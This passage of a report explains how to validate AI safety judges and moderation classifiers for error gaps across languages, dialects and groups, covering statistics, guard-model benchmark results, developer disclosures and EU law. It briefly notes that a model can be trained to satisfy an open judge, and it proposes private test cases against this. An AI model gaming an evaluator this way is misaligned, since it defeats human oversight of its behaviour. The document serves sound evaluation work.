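The protocol also calls for separate sets of two kinds of text that get little attention in most tests. One is harmful text with no telltale words, such as a stranger's friendly offer of money to a child. The other is text that mixes languages or uses a script other than the language's usual one, such as Hindi in Latin letters.

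The team should keep the finished cases out of training data and replace some of them regularly, because abusive vocabulary changes.

### Fixing the threshold

The team should choose the threshold on one set of labelled texts and measure errors on another. If it tries several thresholds on the test set and reports the best result, it will understate the errors users will encounter. For a guard model, the team also has to settle the policy text, the prompt and how to treat any middle label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", before testing.

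One threshold can produce different errors in different languages even when the judge is equally weak in all of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested a multilingual toxicity classifier at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier's typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It missed 54.3% of veiled hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese, but it flagged 41.9% of harmless texts in French and 57.8% in Portuguese. The protocol therefore includes a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUC, alongside the error rates.

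### Deciding how many cases to collect

According to simulations in the same paper, if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability takes about 800 cases per group. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. These figures hardly depend on whether the study compares 5, 10 or 20 groups.

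These numbers apply to each comparison, not to the whole study. A team comparing five groups needs 200 harmless and 200 harmful cases for each, or 2,000 in all. Separate results for insults, threats and veiled hate, with harmless counterparts for each, raise the total to 6,000. Detecting 5-point shortfalls in those results would raise it to 24,000. A small team will usually learn more by testing two or three groups properly.

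The figures also assume that the cases are independent, but cases made from the same template tend to pass or fail together. In the paper's test data, each language had about 140 veiled hateful texts but only about 20 templates, and the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as for independent cases. By that measure, the 140 texts gave only about as much precision as 50 independent ones. Writing new templates would have helped more than filling the old ones with more group names.

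### Comparing two groups

Suppose a judge flags 20 of 200 harmless texts from group A and 30 of 200 from group B. The FPRs are 10% and 15%. The protocol recommends giving each rate a Wilson 95% interval. For a rate p measured on n texts, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Unlike the simplest kind of interval, this one never extends below zero, and its width is greater than zero even when the judge flags nothing. Here it runs from 6.6% to 14.9% for group A and from 10.7% to 20.6% for group B.

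The intervals overlap, but that doesn't prove that the rates are equal. With 500 texts per group and the same observed rates as here, the intervals would still overlap slightly, although the difference would be statistically significant. A better method is to calculate an interval for the difference itself. In the example with 200 texts, the difference is 5 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 11.6 points.

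The team therefore can't conclude either that the judge treats the groups differently or that it treats them equally. The data are consistent with no difference and with a rate for group B about twice as high as group A's. The team can conclude that B's FPR is probably above 10%, which may be too high whatever A's rate is. With 800 texts per group and the same rates, the interval for the difference would run from 1.8 to 8.2 points, and the team could report a penalty for group B.

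A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. The tester pools the 400 texts, 50 of which the judge flagged, and splits them at random into two groups of 200. The tester repeats this thousands of times and counts the splits in which the groups' flag rates differ by at least 5 points in either direction. Here, about 17% of the splits do, so chance could easily explain the result.

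The same totals can be much stronger evidence if each message appears in both dialects. Suppose the judge flags both versions of 16 messages, only the A version of four and only the B version of 14, so the totals are still 20 and 30. The tester now shuffles verdicts only within each pair, and only about 3% of shuffles give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4. Pairing helps because the judge is more likely to flag some messages than others in any dialect, and comparing two versions of the same message removes that variation.

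### Comparing many groups

When a study covers many groups, readers look first at the difference between the best and worst error rates. This gap is misleading on its own, because chance produces a gap even when the true rates are equal. If a judge has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups and the team tests 100 cases from each, the expected gap is 9.2 percentage points.

This figure is easy to check. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten values drawn from a bell curve are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is about 3.08 × 3, or 9.2 points. The table shows the simulated gap, in percentage points, for other sizes.

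| Groups compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around an unfamiliar statistic, doesn't work for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The tester draws new samples from the existing cases, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap for each sample and takes the middle 95% of the results. Because the gap can't be negative, the resampled gaps cluster above zero even when the true gap is zero. Resampling also adds noise to rates that are already noisy, which tends to push the highest and lowest further apart. In the simulations, the bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points in only 64% to 76% of runs instead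 of the intended 95%.

A permutation test avoids this by estimating the gap that would appear if the groups didn't matter. The tester shuffles the verdicts across all the groups thousands of times, keeping each group's size fixed, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The average of these gaps is the gap expected under equal treatment. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If cases share a template or an author, the tester has to shuffle them together as a block.

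Under the protocol, researchers report the observed gap, the expected gap, the difference between them and the p-value, separately for false alarms and misses. They also report the highest error rate of any group, with its interval, because a judge that flagged 40% of every group's harmless texts would have no gap in false alarms but would still be too inaccurate to use.

### Five systems in eleven languages

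*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* applies these methods to a keyword list, the multilingual toxicity classifier and three guard models: PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion). For each language, it compares about 140 veiled hateful statements with several hundred harmless texts that resemble hate, all taken from HateCheck and its multilingual counterpart.

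They measured how well each system ranked hateful texts above harmless ones (AUC) and compared the result with the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaker annotators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. The comparison is reasonable because a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts has an AUC equal to its balanced accuracy.

The system fell reliably short of the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The keyword list and the toxicity classifier fell short in every language, and the guard models in 29 of 33 cases. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless texts hateful. Because these labels were disputed, the guard models matched the annotators in French without doing unusually well.

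| | Average of nine other languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi. The paper concludes that the gap between languages grows with capability. However, it tested only three guard models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so the weak results in Arabic and romanised Hindi may be particular to that family. The toxicity classifier, which has a different base, missed only 18.6% of the hateful texts in romanised Hindi, compared with 77.1% for the larger Qwen3Guard, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones.

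Romanised Hindi also shows why a study has to report both false positives and missed hate. The keyword list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test texts are in Latin letters, so the list flagged no harmless texts, its best result in any language, but missed all of the hate. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language and missed more of the hate. A study that reported only false positives would have ranked Hindi as the language in which they performed best.

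One of the paper's main claims, that PolyGuard both over-flags harmless texts and misses hate in Arabic, is weaker than it looks. PolyGuard flagged more harmless texts in Arabic (69.0%) than in any other language, but the gap between its highest and lowest rates was 12.3 points, slightly less than the 12.6 expected by chance in the permutation test. The differences in missed hate are more convincing, because the gap across all the languages was 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected by chance, and it remained significant without Hindi.

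The researchers also tested the guard models outside their intended use, by giving them social media-style statements as if they were requests. Developers built these models to check chatbot requests and replies under broad safety policies, so the results are a poor guide to how they screen real prompts. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some of the systems may have been trained on it, which would make them look better than they are. The paper's own protocol requires matched pairs of hateful and harmless texts, but the texts in this test were not matched.

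Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, and the third advises the company. They disclose these ties, tested none of its products and released their code. The statistical advice doesn't depend on their commercial interest, since anyone can repeat the simulations.

### Keeping the judge separate from what it grades

A study can follow all these steps and still mislead if the judge was also used to make the model it grades. Independence is one of ten requirements that Hartmann and colleagues set out for a successor to Perspective. The first five in the table are technical, and the others concern governance.

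| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and measure behind each result, with a fixed version that others can cite |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Input that can include the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, with a warning when these are missing |
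| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for every supported language |
| Independence | An open-source tool that no vendor controls, kept separate from whatever it evaluates |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and labelling rules open to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity agreed with affected communities, with their disagreements preserved |
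| Accountability | Continuous audits by outsiders, with the findings and the resulting changes made public |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that none can end the service by leaving |

A validation study first needs a judge that is independent of the model being graded, because otherwise the evaluation is circular. Before grading, the team should check whether the judge filtered the model's training data, supplied labels or rewards, or screened the model's outputs. If so, people or a judge with separate training data should do the grading.

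Openness can work against independence, because a developer can download an open judge and train a model to satisfy it. Private test cases with human labels give some protection against this. Contextuality also conflicts with privacy, because a judge that receives the speaker's identity and earlier messages needs more personal data. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

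They judge that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Their paper argues for the requirements but does not test a system built to meet them. However, neighbouring fields offer some examples. Each test in a widely used collection of language model tests from the research group EleutherAI has a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change would make new results incomparable with old ones.

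A team can do the same for its judge. The record should include the model version, the policy text, the prompt, the threshold and any limit on input length. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so it could miss abuse at the end of a long post.

After any change to the judge, the team should rerun the same cases and compare the old and new verdicts pair by pair. It should also add some new cases, because the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

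### What developers disclose

The documentation for current guard models rarely helps with planning a validation study. The fairness section of OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses only BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. The larger model answered 93% of the ambiguous questions and 95% of the clear ones correctly. Neither figure measures how often it wrongly flags text that names a group. The report also gives scores in 14 languages, but these come from a general knowledge test, which OpenAI notes doesn't directly measure classification.

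*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for a guard model it released in June 2026, gives average results on multilingual tests but not results for each language. People wrote the training prompts in English, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. NVIDIA estimates the false positive rate from three general tests of image understanding, assuming that everything in them is safe. The rates are 3%, 6% and 0.1%, but the tests consist of exam questions, scanned documents and science diagrams, which contain little of the text that biased judges tend to flag.

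For the previous version, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* gives "None" as the answer to questions about the involvement of affected groups and measures against bias. The answer to a form's question about which groups NVIDIA tested for comparable outcomes is "Not Applicable".

Meta discloses more about Llama Guard 4. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists its results on Meta's internal test of chatbot replies. In English, the model catches 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, the averages are 43% of harmful replies caught and 3% of harmless ones wrongly flagged. As with romanised Hindi, the FPR alone would suggest that speakers of those languages get better treatment, although the model misses 57% of harmful replies. The average also doesn't show differences among languages as unlike as Thai and French. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt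 formats* explains that the company optimised the model for English and leaves developers to test other languages. Reporting each language separately is possible, since Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a comparison across languages for an earlier version.

None of the documents for these newer models gives an FPR for any dialect or for text that names any group. A buyer should ask the developer for those figures and the number of cases used to calculate each one.

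### What the law requires

The closest legal duty is in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, providers must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million EU users) to break down their accuracy figures by "each official language of the Member States". It doesn't require separate figures for dialects, for languages such as Arabic and Turkish that many EU residents speak, or for the groups a text mentions.

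The Commission introduced standard templates in 2025, and platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight social media platforms. Under the templates, platforms should report accuracy, precision and recall (the TPR) for each of the 24 official languages. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave figures by language, and only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

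The overall figures again show that accuracy can be high when recall is low. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, to two decimal places, but a recall of 52%, so its systems missed nearly half of the content they should have caught. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content but a recall of 0.15%. A recall that low may result from an unusual way of counting, which is another reason for a report to define its measures.

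Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that the accuracy figures published under the Digital Services Act have been almost meaningless, and that the other required figures mostly count actions such as removals and appeals. The newer templates partly address this by including precision and recall. Davy's warning about appeals still applies, because some groups appeal less often than others. If a platform wrongly removes the same number of posts from two groups, but one group appeals half as often, an error rate based on successful appeals will look half as high for that group.

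The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring results by group, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires the instructions for these systems to describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the rule starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act doesn't list ordinary content moderation as a high-risk use, so the rule probably won't cover most safety judges.

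*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends that regulators require platforms to report results by language in the risk assessments already mandatory under EU and British law. Until regulators do, a team that wants error rates by dialect or group has to require them in its contract with the supplier or measure them itself.

### Reporting checklist

A published validation study should include:

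- **Purpose:** the harm the judge should detect, the setting, and the groups chosen before testing.
- **Judge:** the version, policy text, prompt, threshold, input limits and test date.
- **Independence:** any part the judge played in filtering, labelling, rewarding or screening the model it grades.
- **Annotators:** how the team recruited them, their knowledge of the dialect or community, what they saw, and how often they agreed.
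- **Cases:** their source, the number of harmless and harmful texts per group, the number of templates or authors, and the contested cases.
- **Errors:** the FPR and miss rate for every group, with counts and 95% intervals, and the AUC.
- **Gaps:** the observed gap for each kind of error, the gap expected by chance, the permutation p-value, and the worst-served group's rate.
- **Limits:** the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, and the groups, languages and kinds of harm it left out.
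- **Updates:** the changes that will trigger a new test, and the results from earlier versions on the same cases.
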